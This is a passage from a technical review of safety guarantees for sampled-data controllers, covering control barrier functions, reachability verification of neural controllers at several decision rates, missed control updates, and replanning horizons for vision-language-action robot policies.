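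Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022), in *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, choose not to guarantee safety between decisions. Their guarantee, called practical safety, also allows small violations at decision times. For any tolerance R, however small, the state at every decision stays within a distance R of the safe set if the interval between decisions is short enough. The proof requires a smooth enough model of the system and an approximation whose error over one interval shrinks faster than the interval itself. It shows only that a short enough interval exists, so engineers still have to work out its length for their own system.

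Taylor and colleagues argue that safety margins for the time between decisions depend on properties of the system that are hard to estimate. Overestimating these properties makes the controller very cautious, and reducing that caution may require impractically high decision rates. High rates can also cause vibrations or other behavior that the model leaves out. At such rates, they add, safety violations between decisions may be too small to matter or even to detect.

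Whether a small violation matters depends on the hazard. A car can safely cross a boundary by 2 cm if the boundary is a lane marking with free space beyond it, but not if it is another car. An engineer can allow for small violations by placing the boundary some distance before the real hazard, which again adds a margin.

Taylor and colleagues tested their controllers on simulated pendulums, with intervals from 0.05 to 0.5 seconds for a single pendulum and from 0.01 to 0.1 seconds for a double one. They started the pendulums from hundreds of different states and recorded the greatest distance from the safe set. This distance fell as the interval shrank, but only once the interval was short enough. A small distance at one long interval therefore doesn't show that a slightly shorter interval will be safer.

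### Pushing the system away from the boundary

Bahati and colleagues keep the original safe set and modify the controller's action instead. They add a push in the direction that increases h, with a strength proportional to 1/ε. The system then stays in the original safe set, including between decisions, if

δ < μ / (B·(ε·L + M′))

In this formula, μ is the smallest effect the action has on dh/dt near the boundary, and B is the greatest speed at which the state can change. L measures how sharply the controller's action changes with the state, and M′ measures how sharply the action's effect on h changes. A smaller ε makes the push stronger, which may allow a longer interval, but a stronger push can also make the system move faster, which raises B and shortens the interval.

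This formula can require a much shorter interval than necessary, as the wall example shows. Suppose the robot starts at most 1 metre from the wall and the push is 0.5 metres per second away from it, so ε is 2. The robot then approaches at 5x − 0.5 and settles 10 cm from the wall. With μ = 1, B = 4.5, L = 5 and M′ = 0, the formula requires an interval shorter than 0.022 seconds. A direct calculation shows that the robot avoids the wall with any interval up to 0.222 seconds, which is ten times as long.

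Bahati and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their proof assumes that the state moves away from its last measured value as fast as possible, and the constants in the formula are hard to find in practice. They therefore also propose choosing a new action only when the barrier condition is about to fail. This avoids needless decisions, and engineers don't have to calculate the interval. However, a device must monitor the state continuously, so the method reduces the number of control updates but not the number of measurements.

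The approach was tested on a simulated car that tries to drive at 22 metres per second behind a car travelling at about 14. When the simulated car started exactly at the minimum distance from the car ahead, the unmodified controller broke the limit at every decision rate tested. The modified controller could keep the original limit if it decided often enough.

### Barrier functions that account for the interval

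Margins are harder to calculate when the action affects safety only indirectly. A driver controls a car's acceleration, for example, while safety depends on its position. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, extend the guarantee to such systems. For the simpler case in which the action affects dh/dt directly, their condition at each decision is:

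dh/dt ≥ (h_end − h) / δ + ½·M·δ

Here h_end is the value h would have after δ seconds if it fell as quickly as the continuous condition allows. The last term again accounts for changes in dh/dt while the action stays the same.

In the wall example, M is zero and h_end is x·e^(−5δ). The robot may approach at 3.9x per second if it decides every 0.1 seconds, but only at 2.9x per second if it decides every 0.25 seconds. At the longer interval, it ends the step 0.29x from the wall instead of beyond it. This condition sets no maximum interval, because the robot slows down as δ grows.

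In more complicated systems, M matters more as the interval gets longer, and eventually there may be no available action that meets the condition. Liu and colleagues assume a known, smooth model and need an upper limit on M for each interval. To save time, they estimate this limit from three to five points within the interval. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

The method was tested on a simulated wheeled robot with a decision interval of 0.1 seconds. The robot had to reach a target within 5 seconds while avoiding a round obstacle in between. The tests used four starting headings, ranging from straight at the obstacle to sideways.

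| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | The robot cut through the obstacle with the two most direct headings |
| Strict sampling-aware version | The controller ran out of permitted actions with all four headings |
| Relaxed sampling-aware version | The robot avoided the obstacle and reached the target with all four headings |

The relaxed version multiplies h_end by a number between 0 and 1 when the strict condition can't be met. This lets the robot approach the boundary more quickly but still requires h to stay positive. It also loosens the deadline for reaching the target in the same way, since the method treats both constraints as barrier functions. The relaxation makes it more likely that a permitted action exists but doesn't ensure that one always will. When none exists, the theorem gives no guarantee.

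### Carrying a learned certificate into continuous flight

All these repairs need some knowledge of the system, which can be a problem for learned policies. Ray, Nakahira and Kar prove in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control* (2024) that no controller can guarantee zero violations from a single measurement if it doesn't know how the system moves on its own. But a very short history of states and actions can be enough if the controller roughly knows what its actions do.

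In *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, So and colleagues (2026) use a learned policy to fly teams of small drones that carry a load on cables. Each drone's policy outputs an acceleration ten times per second. The system converts this into a target position, and a faster onboard controller steers the drone towards it. During training, a second neural network learns to predict the worst future constraint violation and serves as a discrete-time barrier function.

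Their theorem extends safety at decision times to the whole flight by tightening the constraints. It assumes that a drone is never further than e from its target position, that a position error changes the drone's observations by at most L_O times the error, and that a change in observations changes each constraint by at most L times that change. If the policy satisfies every constraint with a margin of L·L_O·e at each decision, the original constraints hold at all times. For a minimum distance to a stationary obstacle, this means adding e to the required distance.

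The decision interval affects e, although it doesn't appear explicitly in this margin. The target position jumps at every decision while the drone moves smoothly, so the error must reach at least half the length of the jump just before or just after it. If the targets advance at 0.5 metres per second, e is at least 2.5 cm with decisions every 100 ms and at least 5 cm with decisions every 200 ms. An engineer who changes the decision rate has to measure e again.

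In the real flights, the average tracking error stayed below 5.8 cm and was usually between 3 and 5 cm, but the theorem requires the largest error, which could be much bigger. The simulated drones have a radius of 9 cm, so their centres must stay at least 18 cm apart. The real drones flew about 20 cm apart, so adding even a 3 cm margin to the same minimum distance would rule out their formation.

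The proof also treats the surroundings as stationary between decisions. This is reasonable for walls and posts, but other drones can move several centimetres in 100 ms. The proof would need an extra margin for this movement to cover the experiment in which two teams flew around each other, although Choi and colleagues observed no collisions between the teams.

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that the learned policy is already safe at every decision. Tightening the constraints protects only against movement between decisions, so it can't correct a policy that makes unsafe ones. In simulations with five drones and no added disturbances, only 76.2 percent of the drones satisfied all their constraints throughout a run. This fell to 61.4 percent when 5 percent of the messages between drones were lost. Teams of three drones completed all ten test scenarios on real hardware, but ten successes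 can't establish that the assumption holds.

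## Formal verification of the same neural controller at several rates

Reachability analysis, an alternative to barrier functions, computes every state the system could reach and checks that none is unsafe. Two studies used it to analyse one frozen neural controller at several decision rates. In both, the share of starting states that could be proved safe fell as the controller decided more often, although more frequent decisions normally improve control.

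### Computing every reachable state

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a 2026 tutorial, describes the basic procedure. A program takes a set of states, such as a range of positions and speeds, and calculates a second set that must contain every state the system could be in one step later. It then applies the same calculation to the second set, and so on.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between two calculations for a controller that holds each action until its next decision. The first bounds the actions the network could choose anywhere in the current set of possible states. The second uses the equations of motion to calculate how that set changes over one decision interval under those actions. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the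 time they cover.

The exact sets usually have complicated shapes, so programs replace them with larger, simpler ones. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, call a method sound if it declares a system safe only when the system is safe. Using larger sets keeps an analysis sound. But the extra states may include unsafe ones that the system could never reach, so a failed proof doesn't show that the system is dangerous.

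As with barrier functions, checking safety only at the decision times is not enough. Clavière and colleagues study a collision-avoidance controller for drones that decides once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 700 and 600 feet per second close by 1,300 feet in one second, so one could cross the other's 1,000-foot-wide collision circle between two checks.

### Why more steps mean more overestimation

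*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) distinguishes two sources of overestimation. One of them, one-step error, arises when the analysis ignores the link between a state and the action chosen in it. Suppose the state is a number between 1 and 2, and the controller subtracts half of it. The amount subtracted is between 0.5 and 1, and so is the result. An analysis that treats the ranges of the state and the amount subtracted separately must allow for subtracting 1 from 1 and 0.5 from 2, so it gets a range from 0 to 1.5.

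In this example, the error hardly depends on the number of steps. If the controller instead subtracts 5 percent of the state ten times, the final range is about 1.6 wide, compared with 1.5 for the single large step.

Multi-step error comes from dividing the possible states into a grid of cells. After each step, the analysis marks every cell that the new set of reachable states touches, however slightly, and starts the next step from all of those cells in full. This rounding up enlarges the set, and it happens more often in the same physical time when the controller decides more often.

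Cai and colleagues reduce one-step error by analysing the network and the physics together. They reduce multi-step error by unrolling several steps into one large network and rounding only at the end. In a test from a single starting cell, the older method counted 55 cells as reachable after two steps. Analysing the network and physics together reduced this to 40, and unrolling both steps reduced it to 25. But the full problem took 3,955 hours to compute with two-step analysis, compared with 51 hours with one-step analysis.

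### An aircraft that steers by camera

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) analyses a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A simple formula then sets the steering angle. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line.

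Because no one can list every image a real camera might produce, the study replaces the camera with a second neural network that generates a small grey image for each position and heading. Two other inputs account for differences between images taken in the same state. The proofs cover every image this generator can produce within the chosen input ranges, but not every image of a real runway.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues divided the aircraft's positions and headings into a 128-by-128 grid of cells. They worked out which cells the aircraft could reach from each cell, then traced these transitions backwards from the runway edges. This proved a cell safe if no chain of transitions led from it off the runway. They kept the controller the same and changed only how often it acted.

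| Decision rate | Share of cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
| Continuous, with their new method | 84% |

The size of the cells helps explain the zero. Cai and colleagues, who use the same grid, give a position range of 22 metres, so each cell is about 17 cm wide. An aircraft with a heading error of 2 degrees drifts sideways by about 17 cm per second. At 100 decisions per second, it drifts only 1.7 mm per step, but the computed set can spread by a whole cell in each step. The set could therefore spread from the centre line to the runway edge in about 0.6 seconds, while the aircraft would need almost a minute even if it never corrected its heading.

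Rounding also masks the effect of steering. In 10 ms the aircraft's heading changes by less than the height of a cell, so the rounded set still contains the old heading. The analysis therefore has to include an imaginary trajectory in which the aircraft never turns back.

The new method avoids rounding after every decision by replacing the network within each cell with a linear formula plus a margin of error. A standard reachability program can then treat the steering as continuous and move the set forward over a longer period before rounding. If the set leaves the region for which the formula was fitted, the method enlarges the region and tries again.

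A controller that decides 100 times per second should behave much like a continuous one, so the zero probably comes from the analysis rather than the controller. Still, the 84 percent is not a proof for 100 decisions per second, because a proof would have to account for the controller holding each action for 10 ms, for example with an analytic margin.

### Most of the soundness checks did not finish

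The method is sound only if the network's output always stays within the margin around the linear formula. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues estimated these margins and then tried to prove them with two verification programs, α,β-CROWN and nnenum. For about 80 percent of the cells, the programs could neither prove nor disprove the margin. Most α,β-CROWN queries ran out of time even with a 12-hour limit, and most nnenum queries ended in errors.

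Most of the completed checks succeeded, but a few found outputs about 5 percent beyond the permitted range. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues then widened the margins by 10 percent and repeated the analysis, which lowered the share of safe cells for continuous steering from 84 to 83 percent. The result therefore doesn't depend much on the margins, but it isn't a complete proof.

The fixed-rate runs used the same estimated bounds on the network, so their percentages have the same weakness. The comparison between rates is more reliable than any single percentage because every run used the same bounds.

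The failed checks have since become a test for verification software, listed as LinearizeNN in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). One suspected cause of the failures was that the programs could not directly accept checks that relate the network's output to its input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a new specification language that adds support for linear constraints of this general kind. This makes such checks easier to write, though not necessarily faster to complete.

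### Emergency braking at 20, 10 and 5 decisions per second

Cai and colleagues also analyse a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle. One network estimates the distance from a camera image, and a second chooses the braking force from that distance and the car's speed. The grid of 100 by 100 cells covers distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second. An image generator again replaces the camera.

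The researchers first ran 5,000 simulations from random points in each cell and marked a cell as unsafe if any run ended in a collision. They then tried to prove the remaining cells safe by unrolling one, two or three steps.

| Decisions per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | Proved safe, 2 steps | Proved safe, 3 steps | Inconclusive after 3-step analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
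| 20 | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 (38.7%) |
| 10 | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 (7.4%) |
| 5 | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 (3.5%) |

(The paper's appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 decisions per second. The table follows the main text.)

At 10 decisions per second, there were 58 more unsafe cells out of 10,000 than at 20, a relative increase of 1.7 percent. At 5 decisions per second, there were 154 more than at 20, a relative increase of 4.4 percent. The percentages of inconclusive cells are instead shares of the whole grid, and all three come from the three-step analysis.

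At 20 decisions per second, the one-step analysis could not prove that even a car almost 60 metres away and barely moving was safe. The cell for this car includes speeds up to 0.3 metres per second, so the car travels at most 1.5 cm per step, but the analysis rounds to whole cells and allows it to advance 60 cm. The equations in Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, show that the car slows by at least 0.13 metres per second in each step, so it would soon stop. But it can still be in the lowest speed cell after one step, and the analysis then treats its speed as anything up to 0.3 metres per second again.

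The number of proved cells depends mainly on the physical time between roundings. Rounding every 0.1 seconds proves 384 cells at 20 decisions per second (every two steps) and 390 at 10 (every step). Rounding every 0.2 seconds proves 2,892 cells at 10 decisions per second (every two steps) and 2,859 at 5 (every step). Most of the apparent advantage of deciding less often therefore comes from less frequent rounding in the analysis.

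### Unproved cells that turned out to be safe

Akinwande and colleagues later used the same image generator and settled every cell at 20 decisions per second, proving 6,536 safe and finding the other 3,464 unsafe. All but one of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left inconclusive were therefore safe.

The method combines several analyses. The one that resolved the most cells, 3,774, computes which states the system can reach from the starting cell by an intermediate time, then works backwards from a collision to find the states at that time that could still lead to one. If the two sets don't overlap, the starting cell is safe. The whole analysis took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of which went to the cells that had been inconclusive.

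This result allows a proper comparison of the rates. The controller is safe from 6,536 cells at 20 decisions per second. It can be safe from at most 6,479 at 10 and at most 6,383 at 5, because simulations from all the other cells had already produced collisions. Yet Cai and colleagues had proved more than twice as many cells safe at 5 decisions per second as at 20, so the rate with the most proved cells also had the most collisions.

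The difference in safety is small, and the physics model may explain much of it. The model moves the car through each step at the speed it had at the start of the step, so a braking car travels too far. A car braking from 15 metres per second travels about 0.4 metres too far with 50 ms steps and 1.5 metres too far with 200 ms steps. If Cai and colleagues lengthened the model's time step along with the decision interval, this error alone could add roughly 60 unsafe cells at 10 decisions per second and 190 at 5, compared with the 58 and 154 they found.

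If an engineer can prove a starting state safe at 5 decisions per second but not at 20, that can be a good reason to choose the slower rate, because the slower controller has stronger evidence of safety. Failing to prove safety at 20 does not show that the faster controller is unsafe, so a safety report should list unsafe and inconclusive cases separately.

These results apply to the image generator rather than to a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues measured how well generators reproduced the structure of new simulated camera images, using a score on which 1 means a perfect match. The generator used in the fully resolved benchmark scored 0.449, compared with 0.713 for one they trained themselves. For a colour version, they used a generator of their own and resolved just over 80 percent of the cells.

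### Missed updates

Both studies keep the decision rate constant during each run, but ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note that the rate fluctuates in practice. Separate proofs at 10 and 20 decisions per second would not cover a controller that switches between the two, because it could reach states at one rate that are unsafe at the other.

One common model keeps the schedule fixed but allows the controller to miss at most m updates in any K consecutive decisions, for example because the computer is busy. This limit counts steps, so the time it allows without a new command depends on the decision interval. With at most 2 misses in 5, a controller that decides every 200 ms can go without a new command for two intervals in a row, or 0.4 seconds. At 50 ms, the same limit allows only 0.1 seconds. If the computer stalls long enough to miss one update at 200 ms, it could miss four at 50 ms and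 break the limit.

*SAW* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that checks safety under limits on missed control updates. The tool divides the safe region into cells and calculates where each cell can lead in one interval, once with a successful update and once with a miss. After a miss, the control input is zero. The tool then follows every permitted pattern of K updates and discards any cell from which the system could leave the safe region. Finally, it repeatedly discards cells that could lead to a discarded one. A system that starts in one of the remaining cells stays safe forever as long as the limit on misses holds.

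In one example, a controller acts every 0.2 seconds and may miss 2 updates in 5. Of 2,500 cells, 1,908 pass the check over five updates and 1,622 remain at the end. These 1,622 cells contain all the starting states that Huang and colleagues wanted to verify. The tool also succeeded on their five other examples, but all six have only one or two state variables and use simple control formulas rather than neural networks.

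Cell size also affects whether verification succeeds. For one of these systems, the tool could not verify the starting states with 15 divisions per variable but could with 100.

The guarantee also depends on what the system does after a missed deadline. Setting the input to zero may be harmless for a car's steering but not for a drone's rotors. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2021) compares setting the input to zero with holding the previous one. It also distinguishes between discarding a late computation and letting it finish in the next interval. An engineer who changes any of these choices needs a new analysis, even if the number of misses stays the same.

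### Stability is not safety

Vreman and colleagues study stability, meaning that the system eventually settles at its target. In a linear system, each successful or missed update multiplies the state by a matrix. They calculate the joint spectral radius, which is the fastest average growth per step that any permitted sequence of successful and missed updates could produce. If it is below 1, the system settles under every permitted sequence.

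A stable system can still break a safety limit on its way to the target. Suppose a successful update halves the distance from the target, a missed update increases it by half, and two updates in a row are never missed. A miss followed by a success multiplies the distance by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the system is stable. But suppose it must also stay within 1.2 metres of the target. If it starts 1 metre away and misses the first update, it moves to 1.5 metres and breaks the limit. It is safe only if it starts within 0.8 metres. A system can also be safe without ever settling, if it keeps oscillating within its limits.

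In *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove stability for neural controllers that update at irregular times. In one version, the controller receives a new measurement only when the state has changed enough since the last one. In the other, it calculates in advance when it will need the next measurement, so nothing has to monitor the state in the meantime.

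Ma and colleagues' method requires a linear model of the system and limits on what the model leaves out. It bounds how the network can respond near the target, then searches for an ellipsoid of starting states from which the system is certain to settle. The search also selects the settings that determine when the controller updates, to make the ellipsoid as large as possible. They demonstrate the method on a simulated inverted pendulum.

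The proof requires a measure of the pendulum's distance from the target to fall from one update to the next, but allows it to rise in between. The pendulum can therefore swing further from the target between updates and still meet the theorem's conditions. If there were a wall nearby, an engineer would also have to prove that the pendulum never hits it between updates.

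## Running a trained policy faster, slower or with fewer replans

Engineers can also run one trained policy at several rates and compare the results. Many recent tests do this with vision-language-action models on robot arms.

Training fixes how many actions such a model predicts in each chunk, but an engineer can still change the execution horizon, which is the number of actions the robot carries out before it observes again and replans.

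Suppose a robot takes 20 actions per second, each a target position for its arm, and replans every 8 actions. The table shows what happens when an engineer changes one setting.

| Change | Time between commands | Time between observations | Speed of the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 ms | 0.4 s | normal |
| Replan after 4 actions | 50 ms | 0.2 s | normal |
| Send the same targets twice as fast | 25 ms | 0.2 s | doubled |
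| Add a target halfway between each pair | 25 ms | 0.4 s | normal |

The last two robots both run "at 40 hertz", but one moves twice as fast and replans twice as often, while the other does neither.

### One model at 20, 40 and 80 commands per second

Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ODE Policy*, trained a model that outputs the velocity of the target position rather than the position itself. A program starts from the previous target and adds up small movements:

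next target ≈ current target + Δ · velocity

The velocity depends on the current target and the latest observation. Because Δ is a physical time, the program can halve it and send twice as many commands, each of which moves the arm half as far. A conventional policy has to interpolate between its actions to do this.

A model trained on 20-hertz demonstrations from LIBERO, a benchmark of 40 simulated tasks with household objects, succeeded in 94.8 percent of test episodes. It succeeded in 93.3 percent at 40 hertz and 92.5 percent at 80 hertz, and took the same time to complete the tasks.

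However, at all rates the model still took only one observation every 0.4 seconds, so its chunks grew from 8 actions to 16 and then 32. This corresponds to the last row of the table. The test shows that finer commands did little harm, but it does not show how the policy would behave if it made new decisions more often.

The small decline may be due to chance. Jia and colleagues tested one trained model in 10 episodes per task, or 400 per rate, which is too few to establish a difference of about two percentage points. They recorded success and completion time in this test, but not collisions or contact forces.

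A separate experiment compared new models trained with different chunk lengths. With one action per chunk, the model took a new observation every 50 ms and succeeded in 76.4 percent of episodes. With four or more actions per chunk, it succeeded in over 91 percent. More frequent observation can therefore make an imitation-trained policy worse, perhaps because small errors in its many separate decisions add up.

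### Playing the same actions faster

Li and colleagues found that chunks of about one second worked best in simulation. They also tested a policy on a real conveyor belt, where a robot arm had to pick a red cube from three moving cubes and put it in a bowl. They recorded the demonstrations at 20 actions per second and ran the trained policy at both 20 and 30.

When the belt moved at 5 cm per second, the faster rate raised success rates substantially. ABPolicy, a version that turns its actions into smooth curves, went from 13 to 93 percent (2 to 14 successes in 15 trials). FASTER, a version that delivers the first actions of a chunk before the rest are ready, went from 0 to 33 percent, also with 15 trials at each rate.

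Li and colleagues explain that the robot finishes each chunk sooner at the higher rate, so the cube moves less before the next observation. ABPolicy carried out about 9 actions per chunk. These take 0.45 seconds at the lower rate, in which time the belt moves 2.25 cm, and 0.3 seconds at the higher rate, in which time it moves 1.5 cm.

But the arm also moved one and a half times as fast, which may have helped it catch the cube. The demonstrations used a stationary, a slow and a medium-speed belt, so the original movements may have been too slow for the fast belt. The test can't separate the effect of faster movement from the benefit of fresher observations.

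The higher speed also matters for safety, because an arm that moves 1.5 times as fast has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy if it hits something. The robot's software limited large jumps in the target position, but the study measured neither collisions nor forces, so the improvement from 13 to 93 percent is only in picking up cubes.

### Replanning after fewer actions

Reducing the execution horizon leaves the arm's commanded speed unchanged and lets the robot act on newer information. Li and colleagues tested this with chunks of 20 actions, each chunk lasting one second. They used two versions of the same model, one fine-tuned for 1,000 steps and the other for 5,000, and ran 45 trials per setting.

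The version with less training did best when it replanned after 5 actions, with 71.1 percent success. The version with more training did best after 15 actions, with 66.7 percent. Its measurements show what more frequent replanning cost:

| Actions before replanning | Time they cover | Model calls per successful trial | Time to complete the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 s | 61.0 | 15.1 s |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 22.5 | 11.0 s |
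| 15 | 0.75 s | 12.1 | 8.6 s |

This version barely moved during the first few actions of each chunk, so when it replanned after 5 actions, its new observation was nearly the same and it predicted the same slow start again. Replanning helps only if the new observation leads to a different action.

Choosing the right execution horizon also helped as much as extra training. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to steer the less-trained frozen model, which raised its success rate to between 64 and 69 percent at an execution horizon of 10. Without reinforcement learning, the same model reached 71.1 percent when it replanned after every 5 actions.

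Frequent replanning is especially disruptive if the robot stands still while the model computes. In these trials, a new chunk took about 0.14 seconds to arrive. A robot that waited this long after every 10 actions would stand still about 22 percent of the time, or about 37 percent if it waited after every 5. Computing the next chunk while the robot moves avoids these pauses, although the world can still change during the computation. At a horizon of 10 actions, policies that waited succeeded in 20 percent of conveyor trials, compared with 60 to 75 percent for methods that computed while the robot moved.

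Short horizons also make the robot switch chunks more often. A robot that takes 20 actions per second switches once a second if it carries out 20 actions from each chunk, and four times a second if it carries out 5. The model predicts each chunk separately, so a new one may start away from where the old one stopped, making the arm jump.

ABPolicy avoids such jumps by fitting each new curve to the actions the robot has just carried out. Real-time chunking, the method of Black and colleagues, matches the start of each new chunk to the rest of the old one. Faster computation helps little if the robot then has to recover from a jump. In a separate task with stationary objects, FASTER delivered a first action in about 0.1 seconds and real-time chunking in about 0.33, but the two were equally successful on the conveyor, and ABPolicy did better than both.

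Jia and colleagues measured the jumps between chunks on a real robot that poured pills from one cup into another. With a conventional policy, the commanded acceleration averaged 6.1 rad/s² where chunks met and 2.8 rad/s² within them. With ODE Policy, which starts each chunk from the last target, the averages were 1.1 and 0.8 rad/s². Sudden acceleration strains the motors and could be dangerous near people. Measuring acceleration is closer to a safety test than measuring success rate, but they did not compare their results with a safety limit.

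### Execution horizon and sampling depth

Many vision-language-action models create a chunk by refining random numbers over several steps. The number of steps is called the sampling depth, and engineers often reduce it to save time. In *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of reducing it depends on how long the robot follows each chunk.

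The table shows success rates for frozen models of π0 and its successor π0.5 on LIBERO-Long, which contains the longer LIBERO tasks, and on RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots.

| Benchmark and model | Actions before replanning | 10 refinement steps | 2 refinement steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, π0 | 5 | 81.2% | 78.5% |
| LIBERO-Long, π0 | 20 | 86.9% | 90.5% |
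| RoboTwin, π0.5 | 10 | 73.8% | 66.9% |
| RoboTwin, π0.5 | 25 | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| RoboTwin, π0.5 | 50 | 57.7% | 59.3% |
| RoboTwin, π0 | 10 | 37.0% | 39.2% |
| RoboTwin, π0 | 25 | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| RoboTwin, π0 | 50 | 33.9% | 35.8% |

In the first five rows, more refinement helped at short horizons and hurt at the longest one. The pattern didn't appear for π0 on RoboTwin, where two steps did slightly better at every horizon.

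Yang and colleagues explain the reversal by how much the chunks vary. For the same observation, chunks produced with two refinement steps have about half the spread of those produced with ten, and nearly the same average. A robot that replans soon can correct an unusual chunk, but the deviations add up if it follows the chunk for 20 actions.

Variety can even be useful when the robot replans often. In one test, Yang and colleagues reused the same random numbers for every new chunk. At a horizon of 5 actions, success with ten refinement steps fell from 81.2 to 42.3 percent, while success with two steps fell only from 78.5 to 72.9 percent. Frequent replanning therefore seems to help partly by giving a struggling robot another random attempt, not only by supplying a newer observation. Repeated attempts raise the success rate but could also increase contact with the surroundings, which the tests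 did not count.

Moving from 5 actions and ten steps per model call to 20 actions and two steps cut π0's average computing time per action from 14.3 to 2.6 ms. Most of this 5.6-fold saving comes from calling the model a quarter as often, since each call still takes about 51 ms, compared with 72 ms before. At LIBERO's 20 actions per second, the second setting takes a new observation only once a second instead of four times.

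On a real arm that took 25 actions per second, Yang and colleagues compared replanning after 10 actions with carrying out the whole chunk. They ran 40 trials for each combination of model, task and settings. In four tasks with stationary objects, when the robot carried out the whole chunk, it did better with two refinement steps than with the default number. But in the fifth task, where the robot had to take a tomato from a turntable moving at about 8 cm per second, carrying out the whole chunk failed badly with either number of steps.

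A whole π0 chunk is 50 actions and lasts two seconds, during which the tomato travels about 16 cm. During 10 actions, it travels about 3 cm. An engineer who tuned the horizon on stationary objects could therefore choose a setting that fails when objects move. Yang and colleagues measured success and computing time, so their results don't show whether the failed attempts also caused collisions.

### Choosing the horizon during a task

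With a fixed horizon, the robot may also take its new observation at the wrong moment. In *Continue or Replan?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept a horizon of 50 actions but shortened the first chunk, which shifted every later replan. In a task of placing two shoes, success ranged from 80 to 92 percent depending on the shift. In one failed run, the robot closed its gripper based on an outdated prediction. With a different shift, it replanned just before the grasp and succeeded.

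Across 50 tasks, the average success rate was 93.7 percent with the best shift for each task and 82.5 percent with the worst. Some of this gap is probably luck, because the highest of 50 measurements tends to be too high and the lowest too low. If a policy had the same 88 percent chance of success at every shift, and each shift were tested with 100 independent runs, the highest and lowest of 50 measured rates would typically differ by about 14 points.

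Xu and colleagues then trained a small network to choose the horizon while the main model stayed frozen. The candidates are 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 50 actions. At each candidate except the last, the network gives a probability of continuing, so the chance of choosing the k-th candidate is:

p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ₋₁ · (1 − pₖ)

If every probability of continuing is 0.9, the robot carries out all 50 actions about 48 percent of the time.

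The network is trained by reinforcement learning. A failed run earns 0, and a successful run earns 1 plus an adjustment for the number of model calls. A success earns 1.42 with half as many calls as the fixed schedule and 0.82 with twice as many, which encourages the robot to look less often whenever that doesn't reduce success. The reward contains no penalty for collisions, so a robot that knocks something over but completes its task earns as much as one that completes it cleanly.

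Adaptive Action Chunking chooses the horizon without a network trained for it. It samples several possible chunks and replans early if the actions are uncertain. Li and colleagues found that this never beat the best fixed horizon on the conveyor. Uncertainty can be high because several actions are equally good, in which case a new image doesn't help, and it can be low just before an object moves away, when the robot needs a new one. Sampling 20 chunks also about doubled the wait for the first action, from 0.14 to 0.29 seconds.

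Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Commit While Futures Agree*, compare the predicted results of the actions instead. Their method, CA³C, samples three chunks and uses a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change, to imagine the outcome of each. At every future step k it calculates:

Uₖ = Dₖ / Mₖ

D measures how much the three imagined scenes differ from their average, and M measures how much they differ from the present scene. If the chunks change the scene greatly but in the same way, U stays near zero. The robot replans at the point where U begins to rise faster.

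| Method | Default fixed horizon | Adaptive horizon | Other fixed horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned network, RoboTwin | 89.9% with 50 actions | 93.9% | – |
| CA³C with π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 88.1% with 5 actions | 93.5% | 92.9% with 8 or 10 actions |

The last column suggests that most of CA³C's gain on this benchmark came from following chunks for longer. Without CA³C's other component, which picks the chunk closest to the average outcome, the adaptive horizon scored 91.3 percent, lower than fixed horizons of 8 or 10 did. The fixed-horizon tests used half as many runs, so these small differences are uncertain.

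Both methods also raised success rates on real robots. The learned network raised success from 74 to 92 percent at grasping a bottle and from 44 to 84 percent at hanging up a mug. CA³C raised average success on two sorting tasks from 67 to 72 percent. These rates do not measure collisions or other violations.

All three methods choose the horizon before the robot starts to move. If a person reaches into the workspace after that, the robot doesn't account for them until the next replan. Agreement between imagined futures doesn't show that a plan is safe, since all of the futures could contain the same collision. An inaccurate world model can also produce false agreement, as Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

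### Repeating an action until the state changes

Reinforcement learning agents can also learn to set their own decision interval. In methods with elastic time steps, the policy outputs both an action and its duration. FiGAR, an early method of this kind, chooses how many times to repeat the action, for example between 1 and 30. FiGAR-C, a version by Park and colleagues, chooses a length of time instead, up to 50 ms in their main experiments.

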